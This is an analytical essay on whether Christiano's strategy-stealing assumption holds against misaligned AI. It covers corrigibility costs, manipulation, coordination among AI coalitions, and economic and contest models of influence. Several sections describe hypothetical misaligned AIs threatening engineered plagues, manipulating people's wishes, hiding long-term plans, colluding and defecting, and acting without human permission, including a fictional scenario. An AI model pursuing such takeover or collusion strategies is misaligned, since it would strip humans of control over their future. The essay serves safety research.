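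This precaution brings back Dai's original problem, because an AI that accepts every correction will be at a disadvantage when the correction is a mistake. Christiano also didn't explain how an AI would find out what its user would want on reflection, or how the user could check. Dai pointed out that the AI might misunderstand how the user would reflect, or start with mistaken beliefs about the user's mind. Christiano accepted that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail was probably to build one that isn't.

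Dai's argument also doesn't show how much influence users would lose by keeping their AI corrigible. Users can approve a general policy of investing in slow technologies without understanding each investment, and they lose influence only when they overrule a good plan. That might happen constantly or hardly ever, and neither man estimated how often. Dai concluded that it was unjustified to treat successful strategy-stealing as the default until somebody described in detail how an AI could be both corrigible and competitive.

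### Values that depend on living people

An AI that wants paperclips can store a complete description of its goal, but the goal of an AI that does what a person wants is simple to describe only while that person is available. Christiano considers this dependence a big extra liability. Humans also want to stay alive for their own sake, and they may need time and safety to work out what they want.

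A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. The humans' AI couldn't make the same threat in return. It might be able to threaten the complicated infrastructure that machines depend on, and Christiano left open which side would be more vulnerable. In an extreme case, people could go into cold storage until the danger passed. He thinks this would work, although most people would be very unhappy in a world where it was necessary.

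*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same point in terms of power. The death of all humans might increase an AI's power but couldn't increase humanity's. Like Christiano, the essay suggests copying the AI's way of planning instead of its plan. This could close a gap in planning ability, but not a gap in vulnerability. If a plague harms only one side, an equally clever AI on that side may have no better option than to defend against it. The resources needed for that defence will depend on biology and on how much warning people get.

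Rivals could also attack a person's wishes. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants," they can interfere with it by changing what Paul wants, without killing him. The obvious defence is to stop talking to other people except in tightly controlled settings. Christiano thinks manipulation could be a worse problem than physical attack because people would be fairly willing to isolate themselves from physical dangers but would find losing contact with one another a much greater sacrifice.

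Persuasion could also shift influence without targeting anyone's AI. It may be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than of subtler values. If so, people who hold the simple ideology can gain influence by arguing for it, and people with other values can't copy this strategy. Christiano credits Dai with emphasising this problem and considers it more important than human fragility, because it matters before anyone has powerful AI. He endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, but if someone used a computer to search through huge numbers of arguments until one worked, he wouldn't conclude that the result was probably fine.

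It's unclear whether this asymmetry would help misaligned AI. Few people would find an AI's wish for paperclips attractive, so the AI would have to win them over to something else that served its goal. Experiments can measure how persuasive an AI system is, but a very persuasive system could argue for any set of values, including humane ones. Finnveden added that persuasion gives an advantage only while humans are an important part of the strategic environment. Winning people over would achieve little if machines held nearly all the power.

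### Scruples about means

People care about how they acquire resources as well as how much they acquire. An agent without such scruples could gain more by doing things that others refuse to do. Christiano includes this in his eleventh way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, along with the human tendency to spend resources instead of saving them for the long run. He thinks strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to suppress anyone who lacks them. He doesn't expect the effect to be large, because most human preferences seem compatible with gathering and defending resources.

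In a more disturbing example, Dai suggested that the most efficient way for an AI to gain resources might involve running vast numbers of computer processes that suffer. People who objected to this couldn't copy the plan without doing something they considered terrible, and the AI might even choose the plan for that reason. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure this was possible.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, that a paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when agents with good values are not. He extended the worry to politics. He pointed out that the success of liberal societies, which some people find reassuring, amounts to about a hundred years of evidence from a small part of the range of possible political strategies. Tyranny or exploitation might be more competitive under other conditions.

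This disadvantage applies to any agent with scruples, whatever its other values. Carlsmith acknowledged that a bad value system might include moral rules of its own, in which case neither side would gain an advantage from ruthlessness. He also listed two advantages that don't depend on ruthlessness. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can avoid spending resources on making sure that they do. An agent that spends little time reflecting can act sooner than a cautious one, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

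### Values that cannot be bargained with

Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if people solved the technical problem of alignment. He expects human workers to be uncompetitive at nearly every job in the long run, but he doesn't think this settles the question. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. AI systems could similarly do all the work under the direction of human values. Those values would then compete with other values that had equally capable AI systems working for them.

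One danger is a competition that leaves everyone worse off. Carlsmith's example comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper by the economist Robin Hanson. Several parties race to colonise the universe, each burning huge amounts of resources to get ahead of the others. They would all prefer to go more slowly and have more left at the end, but any party that slowed down alone would fall behind. An arms race works the same way if both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else.

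Parties in such a race could agree to slow down. All of them would prefer a slower race, so they only need commitments they can trust. Carlsmith admits that this is difficult, but he is optimistic because no party wants the waste and better technology may make commitments more reliable. A human group and a paperclip maximiser could make such an agreement, since both want to have resources left to use.

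His harder case is an agent with locust-like values, which wants to grow and consume resources for their own sake. When such an agent reaches a new galaxy, it might burn almost everything there to travel 1% faster to the next one. Neither a human group nor a paperclip maximiser would want to copy this, because both need the galaxy for something. Yet the small difference in speed could matter a great deal, because if two fleets set out together along the same line of galaxies, the one that is 1% faster will reach every galaxy first.

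Pointing out that both sides would save resources by slowing down won't persuade this agent, because it doesn't want to save them. Carlsmith compares the situation to cooperating with a leopard. The same problem applies to weapons if the agent enjoys building them. Some bargains may still be possible, since an agent that wanted to consume as much as possible might accept a guaranteed region of space instead of risking a war. But that deal wouldn't prevent the waste in the agent's own region.

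Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require people to prevent or restrain this kind of competition. They might ban the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limit space colonisation and the build-up of military power. He finds these measures frightening, because a government strong enough to enforce them could become a tyranny or stop growth and learning.

Carlsmith also conceded that his example was "a little cheat-sy." He had picked the value system that would cause the most trouble for the strategy-stealing assumption, which is very demanding if it has to hold against every possible value system. Locust-like values can distort the division of influence only if some agent has them and gets enough resources to compete. He thinks there is some pressure toward such values, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may have an advantage over those that value it only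 as a means. When an audience member pointed out that no full-blown locusts exist today, he replied that the same reasoning would apply to agents only partly like them.

### Whether defence has the advantage in space

Locust-like agents would be much less dangerous if they couldn't take territory from others. Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space warfare, which surprised him. Their argument, which he described only briefly, is that everyone's ships eventually reach the maximum possible speed, and that a party that has settled a galaxy can hold it against attackers.

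A commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and concluded that doing nothing about locust-like values might lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. The 20% figure follows if agents with such values would destroy almost nothing when defence has the advantage and almost everything when it doesn't.

The comment gives no physical calculation for the 80% and calls the dynamics of space combat and exploration "obviously unclear," so the figure is best read as one person's guess. It also combines two questions, because a strong defence protects settled galaxies but doesn't determine who reaches the empty ones first. The argument needs the claim about maximum speed to answer the second question. If every fleet can get close to the speed of light using a small part of its resources, burning a whole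 galaxy gains almost nothing. But if burning more fuel keeps increasing a fleet's speed, locust-like agents could claim most of the empty galaxies without attacking anyone.

The commenter proposed two other dangers that might destroy a comparable amount of value. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If it can be triggered, an agent with very few resources could do so anywhere that wasn't policed, and no local defence would help. The other is a race to launch space probes early, which would disadvantage people who wanted to think first. The commenter therefore supported serious precautions unless people knew that defence had a large enough advantage.

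## Arguments that AI coalitions could coordinate better than human ones

Two groups with equal resources and equally achievable goals can differ in how well their members work together. Christiano's argument requires each human group to be as well organised as the AI. Unlike people, an AI system may be able to copy itself, pass on exactly what it has learned, and make promises that others can check by reading its code. If these abilities make AI systems better at acting together, they will gain more influence than human groups from each dollar or computer chip.

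### United AI systems and divided humans

The ninth failure in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which Christiano credits to Dai, arises because some long-term goals are easier to discuss, formalize and reason about than others. Agents with such goals can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. People who don't yet know what they want can't do this, so if they start a joint venture, they must find a way to govern the resources it produces. Misaligned AI systems with 1% of the world's resources might therefore form one very efficient coalition, while the humans who hold the rest fail to form 99 equally efficient ones.

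Christiano pointed out that the damage is limited by how much efficiency a large coalition gains. Suppose the AI systems hold 1% of resources, and unity lets them get e times as much influence from each unit as humans get. Their share of influence would then be e/(99 + e), which is about 2% if they are twice as efficient and about 9% if they are ten times as efficient. They would need to be 99 times as efficient to reach half. The formula applies only to a one-off advantage. If better coordination made the AI systems' resources grow faster every year, their share would keep rising.

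The damage also depends on how well people can pool their influence before they agree on what it is for. Christiano suggests a lottery as one method. Suppose 100 people contribute equal amounts to a pool, and a random draw eventually gives one of them control of it. Each has a 1% chance of controlling 100 times what they put in, so nobody's expected influence changes, but the winner can use the whole pool without anyone else's agreement. The draw can wait until people have had time to become wiser, and they can bargain about what to do with the universe before they know who will win.

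People could instead divide the coalition's output fairly and negotiate later about how to use it. They could let members vote to overrule certain uses of resources, or put a trusted party in charge of some decisions. Christiano thinks these methods are good enough that the ninth failure probably won't be a big problem. He acknowledges that many of them work much better among people who have similar preferences, or who at least trust one another not to demand concessions by threatening to do something terrible.

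A lottery is fair in expectation, but it appeals only to people who value a hundred times the influence about a hundred times as much. People who would rather have a small, certain share will prefer division or voting, which leave members with more to argue about. A human coalition may therefore have to give up some efficiency to keep its members.

### Why organisations stop growing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) described an advantage that doesn't require explicit goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Many industries have economies of scale, meaning each unit costs less to produce as the company grows. Fixed costs are one reason, since a company that doubles its sales doesn't have to design its product twice. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and the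 company stops growing once that cost outweighs the gains.

Dai attributes most of these coordination costs to differences in what people want. Managers have to monitor staff who would rather do less work, and departments hide information that could lead to budget cuts. If all the workers were AGIs trying to do what the chief executive wanted, they could ask one another for the truth. Nearly all the costs of conflicting goals would disappear, and the company could grow much larger.

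Mergers between monopolies would also become more attractive. Suppose one monopoly sells steel to another that makes cars, and each adds a large profit margin. The cars end up so expensive that some people don't buy one, even though they would pay more than it costs to make. A merged company could get its steel at cost, charge less for its cars and sell more of them. Dai saw no reason, considering only economic efficiency, why it wouldn't be best for copies of one AGI to control everything. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refused to.

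Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGI that people could align, but he doubted that conflicting goals were the only problem. He had worked at large companies whose plans he didn't oppose but found too big and complicated to understand. Dai replied that a company with loyal staff could run each division like a separate business, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination between divisions was worthwhile. Shah said he had become more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had told him that even people whose values match perfectly can coordinate badly.

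They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected competition law and voters to stop any company from taking over the economy, and he was more worried about governments that no longer answered to their people. Dai thought countries that resisted centralisation might fall behind economically and end up with little say in how the universe turned out. He acknowledged that many Western intellectuals had once wrongly expected Soviet central planning to outperform free markets.

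Dai's argument is about AGIs aligned with somebody, so it gives misaligned AI no special advantage. Economies of scale favour the largest united organisation. If people put their 99% of resources under one aligned AI, their organisation would be 99 times the size of the misaligned AI's. A misaligned coalition with 1% benefits only if people stay divided into smaller organisations. They might have good reasons to stay divided, since uniting would mean trusting whoever controlled the AI with almost everything.

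### How much a larger organisation gains

A larger organisation doesn't necessarily get much more from each unit of resources. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, modelled firms that can employ humans, AI agents or both. In their main example, a firm with m workers has an output per worker of

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L measures how competent the workers are and c how well they coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of coordination, which keeps rising with size if c is below 1.

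A firm's best size is 1.75/(1−c) − 1. The human specialists in the example have a c of 0.75, so their best firm size is six workers. If c rises to 0.95, the best size is 34, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. Imas and colleagues call agents "supercooperative" if their c is above 1. A firm of such agents becomes more productive with every agent it adds, and if its market is large enough, it will eventually replace all its smaller rivals.

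The same formula gives much smaller differences in output per worker. Compared with the best human firm of equal competence, a firm with a c of 0.95 is nearly six times as large but only about two-thirds more productive per worker. Raising c to 1 can at most roughly double the human firm's output per worker. A firm of a million agents with a c of 1.05 would produce about four times as much per agent as the human firm. If influence were proportional to output, a misaligned coalition with 1% of the world's resources and this fourfold advantage would have about 4% of the influence.

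These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Imas and colleagues chose the formula to make the example concrete and called it a little "ad hoc." They expect regulation, competition between AI providers and capacity limits to prevent a single giant firm in practice, and they consider current AI models fairly poor at coordinating. The example still shows that a firm could take over a market without getting vastly more from each unit of resources, because a modest cost advantage is enough to drive out rivals if customers always buy the cheapest product.

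*The Headless Firm* (2026) makes the opposite prediction about size. A company does work in-house when that is cheaper than buying it from outsiders. If AI agents can deal with one another through a shared protocol, and checking their work stays cheap, buying from outsiders also becomes easier and large integrated firms become optional. Small human groups could then match a big coalition's efficiency by trading with one another. *The Headless Firm* acknowledges that nobody has tested this against data on how firm sizes change over time. Dai's argument holds only if AI lowers coordination costs inside organisations more than it lowers the costs of trade between them, and he gave no estimate of either.

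### What copies share

Copies of an AI are useful allies only if they want the same outcome. An AI that wants the universe filled with paperclips doesn't care which copy makes them. But if an AI wants to control a factory itself, each copy will want the factory for itself, so they will be rivals. The post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* doubts that cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is trivial. It expects near-copies to end up mostly working for whichever human group created them or works with them most closely.

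If the copies do share a goal about the world, they may keep secrets better than people can. In a comment on Dai's post, a reader quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. This would help it carry out a hidden plan over many years. Loyal copies might also be able to expand a conspiracy without making it harder to hide, which people usually can't do.

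Copies could also share knowledge much faster than people can. *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai. A central system would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned, perhaps by updating its weights. Each useful lesson would then reach the whole company, which would pay to train an expert only once. The company would get more influence from the same resources because it would spend less on training, meetings and repeated mistakes. The argument assumes there is a reliable way to combine what thousands of copies have learned. The essay gives only a 25% chance that its picture is roughly right.

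The same essay gives reasons why such a company might not keep growing. Its internal plans could drift from what customers want unless profits and losses corrected them. Shareholders who knew almost nothing about the company would find it harder to supervise an AI chief executive that knew everything about it. Copying can therefore remove conflicts between workers while worsening the conflict between the company and its owners. Human owners have a strong incentive to accept this risk. *AGIs as collectives* points out that people who had trained one AGI would want to copy it many times to get more work done and to have the copies share what they learned.

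Copies share their weaknesses too, so an opponent who found a way to deceive one could probably deceive them all. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that errors by copies of the same AI may be more closely correlated than errors by different people, and so less likely to cancel out. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes.

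A varied team can also outperform a uniform one. In the model by Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so a low average in either skill pulls it down sharply. A team of only coders has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Adding more copies to a team of identical workers never raises its competence.

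Dai expects AGI to avoid this trade-off because each copy could specialise in a different field and probably keep the original's goals. He contrasts this with an organisation that picks the best whole brain emulation (a hypothetical computer copy of a human brain) for each task, which would end up with a workforce of different people with different goals. Whether AI copies would keep their goals through years of separate training is an open question.

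### Merging goals

AI systems that aren't copies of each other could give themselves a common goal. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each may hide information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging would be much more attractive to two AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

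If two AIs merged into a new one, their goals would be easiest to combine if each had a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The new AI could maximise a weighted average of the two scores, with weights that reflected each side's bargaining power. This would free up the resources the coalition's members had used to monitor each other.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and they build a new AI to maximise the total number of both. If a tonne of steel makes more staples than paperclips, the new AI will make only staples. They could give paperclips more weight, but a better paperclip machine might then lead the new AI to make only paperclips. They would probably do better to tell it to divide the steel in fixed proportions.

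A more basic objection is that modern AI systems are neural networks, which may not contain an explicit utility function. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that, if so, proposing to merge their goals is not much better than proposing to merge those of two humans. A commenter on the post suggests that AI systems which improve themselves may eventually write their values down explicitly to protect them from manipulation and drift. Even without utility functions, they could negotiate a compromise between their values and jointly build a successor that held it.

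The reply adds that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage at both. Two AIs that serve people can also build a joint successor, but they need to capture wishes that those people may not understand themselves. They could avoid this problem by giving the successor a simpler task, such as gathering resources and dividing them fairly, as in Christiano's equitable division, while people decide what they want.

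### Promises that others can check

Groups often fail to cooperate because nobody can be sure the others will keep their word. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Hadfield and Koh describe a solution that humans can't use, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. A player can submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and cheats everyone else. If both players submit this program, they cooperate. If one player switched to a program that cheats, the two programs would no longer match, so the other would cheat too.

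This kind of commitment could save AI systems the cost of courts, guards and deposits. It requires that each party can understand the code it reads and be sure that the same code will make the decisions later. Large neural networks don't currently meet the first condition. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and Hadfield and Koh point out that even the people who build AI agents can't be sure what goals the agents are pursuing. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares reading an AI's code to looking at a person's brain scan to see whether they will keep a promise. One AI could run a copy of another in a test environment, but according to the post, AIs would probably find such tests as hard to set up as humans do.

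Parties that can't read each other's goals can sometimes rely on incentives instead. Two AIs could build a joint successor in a place they both watched and transfer resources to it gradually, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step. They would still face an alignment problem, because they would have to ensure that the successor did what they had agreed.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that uses both methods. Two misaligned AIs spread copies of themselves through every part of a Chinese AI company's work, and each keeps its promises because neither can seize power alone. When they later make a deal with an aligned American AI, mutual dependence is no longer enough, because any of the three might suddenly become much more powerful. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of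 the world's AI computing power and send inspectors to the remaining data centres. Meanwhile the AIs design a new system to enforce the agreement, and making enough special chips to run it takes about a year. Even then, the AIs aren't entirely confident that it will work as intended.

The scenario is evidence that people who have thought hard about agreements between AIs find them plausible but resource-intensive. Because it is fiction, it provides little evidence of how likely they are. The aligned AI in the story can use the same enforcement system as the misaligned ones, so people could also make this kind of commitment.

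An aligned AI may find it harder than a misaligned one to make a promise that nobody can undo. People who can correct an AI or shut it down can also order it to break an agreement, so its partners would need a commitment from those people as well. A misaligned AI that answers to nobody doesn't have this problem. But people can already sign contracts that courts will enforce, whereas Hadfield and Koh note that the systems for identifying and registering AI agents as legal parties don't yet exist. Until they do, an AI working openly for a human company may be able to offer better guarantees than a misaligned AI acting for itself.

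### Copies that don't mind being deleted

Human workers and soldiers want to survive, which makes it expensive to give them dangerous jobs. An AI copy might accept deletion as long as other copies continued its work. In the discussion of his post, Dai quoted a paper by Carl Shulman on groups of brain emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman argued that a country using such workers could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power if other countries banned them. A society run by such groups might also be much more willing to risk massive casualties.

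The advantage depends on what the copies value. Training might produce an AI that wants to stay switched on for its own sake, and its copies would then be as reluctant to die as people are. An aligned AI could be at least as willing to lose copies as a misaligned one, since corrigibility requires it to accept being shut down. But it would have people to protect, so a misaligned coalition might take risks that an aligned one would refuse.

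### Whether misaligned AIs would take each other's side

The ninth failure is worse if all misaligned AI systems join one coalition. People sometimes expect this because developers train different AI systems in similar ways. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that humans are even more alike and still fight. Two misaligned AIs might have completely different goals, and then neither would have any more reason to care about the other's than about ours.

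In the AI Futures Project scenario, the two misaligned AIs join forces because each would probably end up powerless against the United States if it acted alone. According to the commentary on the scenario, each would ideally cooperate while it was useful and defect as soon as it could take power by itself. Such an alliance could break up if one member became much stronger or if people made one of them a better offer.

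The misaligned AIs eventually make a deal with the aligned one, which suggests that they would work with whoever offered the best terms they could rely on. People with 99% of the world's resources could offer a lot, but an AI that expected them to shut it down would have little reason to trust the offer. Whether misaligned AIs side with each other may therefore depend partly on whether people can make promises that the AIs believe.

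### Advantages that aligned AI shares

Only the advantages that people can't get from aligned AI threaten the strategy-stealing assumption.

| Advantage | Does aligned AI share it? | What only misaligned AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same goals | Yes, if the people it serves can agree on its instructions | Nothing |
| Exact sharing of knowledge | Yes | Nothing |
| Merging goals | Partly | Simple goals are easier to combine than human ones |
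| Promises that others can check | Partly | No human can order it to break an agreement |
| Expendable copies | Yes | It has no living people to protect |
| Acting without permission | No | It can move faster and use plans that people would forbid |

The first two rows contain the main arguments for large economies of scale, but people could get the same advantages by using aligned AI. If they had no aligned AI, every row would favour the misaligned coalition.

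The last row comes from the commentary on the AI Futures Project scenario. AI Futures Project expects aligned AI to ask people before making important decisions. The misaligned AI in the scenario helps criminals so that governments will want its help in fighting crime, a plan that the aligned AI wouldn't consider without permission. AI Futures Project also lists two advantages for aligned AI. It is telling the truth when it says it is aligned, and people who believe it will support it. In the scenario, American computing power eventually lets the aligned AI overtake its rivals.

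As with corrigibility, asking people for permission is a small disadvantage if they approve only general plans. But if they insist on approving every deal between AIs, their coalition will move at human speed and lose most of the benefits of having AI systems that coordinate well.

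## Models of saving, growth and appropriation

People could match a misaligned AI at planning and coordination and still lose influence over the long-run future, because they also want houses, holidays and medical care. *The strategy-stealing assumption* lists this as the eleventh way the assumption could fail. Christiano imagines an AI that has 1% of resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for 1 of the 10.9 units spent on influence, so its share of influence is about 9%.

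Christiano calls this a "one-time advantage." He suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long run, so that anyone who cares less about the future has less weight. The contest then continues as before, with the ratio of AI to human resources constant at 1:9.9 instead of 1:99.

A lasting difference in growth has no such limit. If the AI's resources grow faster than people's by g a year, the AI catches up after ln(99)/g years. That is about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point and 46 years if it is ten. A one-time tenfold gain would halve either wait, but without a growth gap the AI would still never catch up.

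### When saving gives a lasting advantage

Spending on the present can cause either kind of loss. Suppose people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund for the long run and reinvest everything it earns. The fund grows as fast as the AI's wealth, so the AI's share of long-run influence stays at 9%. If people instead spend nine-tenths of their investment income every year and investments return 5%, the AI's wealth grows by 5% a year and people's by 0.5%, so the AI catches up in about 100 years.

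Small differences in patience can have large effects. Frank Ramsey suggested in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that society would eventually divide into a thrifty class that had everything it wanted and an improvident class living at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital.

Each household in the model has a discount rate, which is the lowest annual return that will persuade it to keep its capital instead of spending it. If an AI's rate is 1% and people's rate is 3%, both save while capital is scarce and returns are above 3%. Their saving makes capital more plentiful, which lowers returns. Once returns fall below 3%, people start to sell their capital, but the AI keeps buying until returns reach 1%, by which time it owns all the capital.

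Becker assumed that households live forever, keep the same discount rate and pay no taxes. They also can't borrow against future wages, so people who have sold all their capital still have an income from work. If AI systems did nearly all the work and human wages fell close to zero, these people would have almost no income.

In Becker's model, the most patient households end up with all the capital, and they share it if several are equally patient. Suppose a tenth of human wealth belonged to people or foundations exactly as patient as the AI. The other humans would gradually spend their capital, and the AI would end up with 1 part in 10.9, or about 9%, which matches Christiano's figure. His one-time advantage therefore describes the outcome correctly if some people are as patient as the AI.

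If even the most patient people are slightly less patient than the AI, it eventually gets everything, but this can take a very long time. An AI that started with 1% of all resources, and whose resources grew a tenth of a percentage point a year faster than people's, would have less than 3% after 1,000 years, which is as long as Christiano expected people to need strategy-stealing. To reach 50% by then, the AI would need a growth advantage of nearly half a percentage point.

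A misaligned AI might also be impatient. One that cared only about finishing its current task would have no reason to save for the next century, which would give people the advantage. The models describe what happens to patient owners but give no evidence about which goals AI systems will have.

### The value of accurate beliefs

Lawrence Blume and David Easley also considered beliefs in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They studied complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. If total resources are bounded, only people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives in the long run. Everyone else's share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

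Patience and accuracy can compensate for each other. Suppose a fair coin decides each year's harvest. One investor knows that the coin is fair, and another thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. They bet against each other according to their beliefs. For investors who try to maximise the average growth rate of their wealth, the mistake costs

½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02

a year. The mistaken investor therefore loses ground as fast as an accurate investor whose discount rate is two percentage points higher. If the accurate investor started with 1% of the wealth, the two would be level after about 225 years.

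An AI that forecasts better than people could gain on them in this way without being any more patient. People with equally good AI forecasters could make the same bets if they took the advice. They would lose by overruling good forecasts, a problem similar to the one Dai saw with AI that accepts its user's corrections. But here the loss depends on the size of the error. An investor who thinks the coin lands heads 51% of the time loses only about 0.02 percentage points a year.

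The result also depends on complete markets, in which people can insure against every event. No such markets exist, and Blume and Easley showed that their conclusions may fail without them. Someone with mistaken beliefs may save more because of the mistake and end up richer than someone with accurate beliefs. Attitudes to risk also matter if total resources can grow without limit. Patience and accuracy are still advantages under these conditions, but neither guarantees ending up with everything.

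### Whether taxes could stop the drift

Christiano suggests that a majority might take back the AI's advantage by taxing savers. In a model like Becker's, a progressive tax on capital income can let patient and impatient owners both keep capital. If investments return 5%, an 80% tax leaves the AI with the 1% it needs to keep its capital, and a 40% tax leaves people with the 3% they need. Neither side then has a reason to buy the other's capital or sell its own.

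A flat wealth tax can keep the AI's share of wealth small if the tax is high enough. Suppose a government takes a fraction t of everybody's wealth each year, including the AI's, and adds all of it to people's wealth. If the AI's wealth would grow faster than people's by g a year without the tax, its share settles at 1 − t/g, or falls towards zero if t is at least as large as g. In the example where the AI's wealth grows 4.5 percentage points faster, its share would settle at 78% with a 1% tax and 11% with a 4% tax.

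Such a tax works only if a government can find the AI's assets and wants to tax them. The AI could move its wealth to a country with lower taxes, or use some of it to lobby against the tax while it was still small. The tax also falls on patient humans, whose savings are the main source of human influence over the long run. People would do better if the government invested the revenue for the future instead of giving it to voters to spend.

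### Fighting over shares

Saving builds influence only while others respect the saver's property. If they don't, the outcome depends on how resources turn into success in a fight. Economists describe this with a contest function. In a common version, a side that commits x units against an opponent's y gets a share of the prize equal to

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where r measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. When r is 1, shares are proportional to resources. When r is higher, the larger side gets more than its proportion, and when r is lower, the smaller side does. With more than two parties, each party's share is its own x^r divided by the sum for everyone.

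Shares also depend on whether people fight as one body:

| r | AI with 1% against a united 99% | AI with 1% against 99 equal groups | AI with 10% against 90 equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 53% |

In the middle column, an AI that is one of 100 equal competitors gets 1% of the prize however decisive resources are. This is the symmetry behind Taylor's theorem and Christiano's argument. The other columns show how much the result depends on the competitors being equal in size. If r is 2, a misaligned coalition with a tenth of the world's resources gets more than half of the prize against people divided into small groups, but only about 1% against people who unite. If r is 0.5, people get more of the prize if they stay divided.

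Nobody knows what r would be in a contest for the long-run future, and it could change as technology does. The function also leaves out skill, geography and surprise. It still shows that influence is proportional to resources only if r equals 1 or the parties have about the same resources.

The table assumes that both sides commit everything they have, but people would rather use most of their resources for something else. Jack Hirshleifer modeled this choice in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. What they produce goes into a common pool, and the resources they put into fighting determine how they share it. The poorer side often improves its position, because it loses less by neglecting production and gains more by taking a share of what the richer side makes.

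In the simplest version, r is 1 and each unit spent on production adds one unit to the pool. Suppose one side starts with 70 units and the other with 30. Each does best by spending 25 on fighting, which leaves 50 for production. They split the output equally, so the side with 30% of the resources gets half.

With 1 unit for the AI and 99 for people, the AI spends its whole unit on fighting. If people spent nothing on fighting, they would lose everything, but each unit they spend on it reduces the output to be shared by one unit. Their best choice is to spend 9, which leaves 90 units of output. People get 81 of these and the AI gets 9, so an AI with 1% of the resources ends up with 10% of the output.

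The richer side does better when spending on fighting is more decisive. If the decisiveness parameter r is 2, people do best by spending about 5.7 units on fighting, and the AI gets about 3%. That is less than in the previous case, but 300 times what the AI would get if people spent everything on fighting. Hirshleifer found that the richer side pulls further ahead only when fighting is decisive enough.

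His model assumes that nobody's output is safe and that neither side can disarm or destroy the other. People with 99% of the world's resources might instead use many of them on one war to remove the AI, then return to producing. Laws and police serve a similar purpose in normal times, because with them, protecting property against a small thief takes few resources. The paradox is therefore strongest where a majority must keep tolerating a minority that takes from it.

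### An AI that can take from the weak

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an economy where the AI's initial resources hardly matter. It builds on Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle," in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one at no cost. The AI begins with no resources and no strength but can invest in becoming stronger.

The AI compares the resources it would take from the next person with the resources it would use to become slightly stronger than that person. It can use only what it has already taken, so overpowering its first victims must require almost no resources. Gans mentions persuasion and trade as ways for an AI to start. If the next person's resources always exceed what the extra strength requires, the AI continues until it has taken everything.

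Suppose that people's resources add up to 1 and are spread evenly across levels of strength from 0 to 1. If the AI must use s² in resources to reach strength s, it stops at strength 0.5, having taken 0.5 and used 0.25. Beyond that point, getting stronger would use more resources than it brought in. If reaching strength s uses only a third of s², every increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI takes everything.

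Gans then argued that the AI might choose not to start gathering power. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, a paperclip-making AI would have to switch on a second AI whose goal was to gather power. The second AI would become stronger than the first and take its resources too, so no paperclips would be made. The first AI would face the same control problem as the people who built it. A sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee this and switch on only research assistants, which can't take anything by force.

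If that is right, the AI has to get all its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concluded that it couldn't make people worse off. He added that a ban on AIs owning property might enforce itself, because AIs might gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around them. But if AIs could own property, one that only traded could still gain influence by saving. People who sold it their capital might be content with each sale but have little say over the future once they had sold everything.

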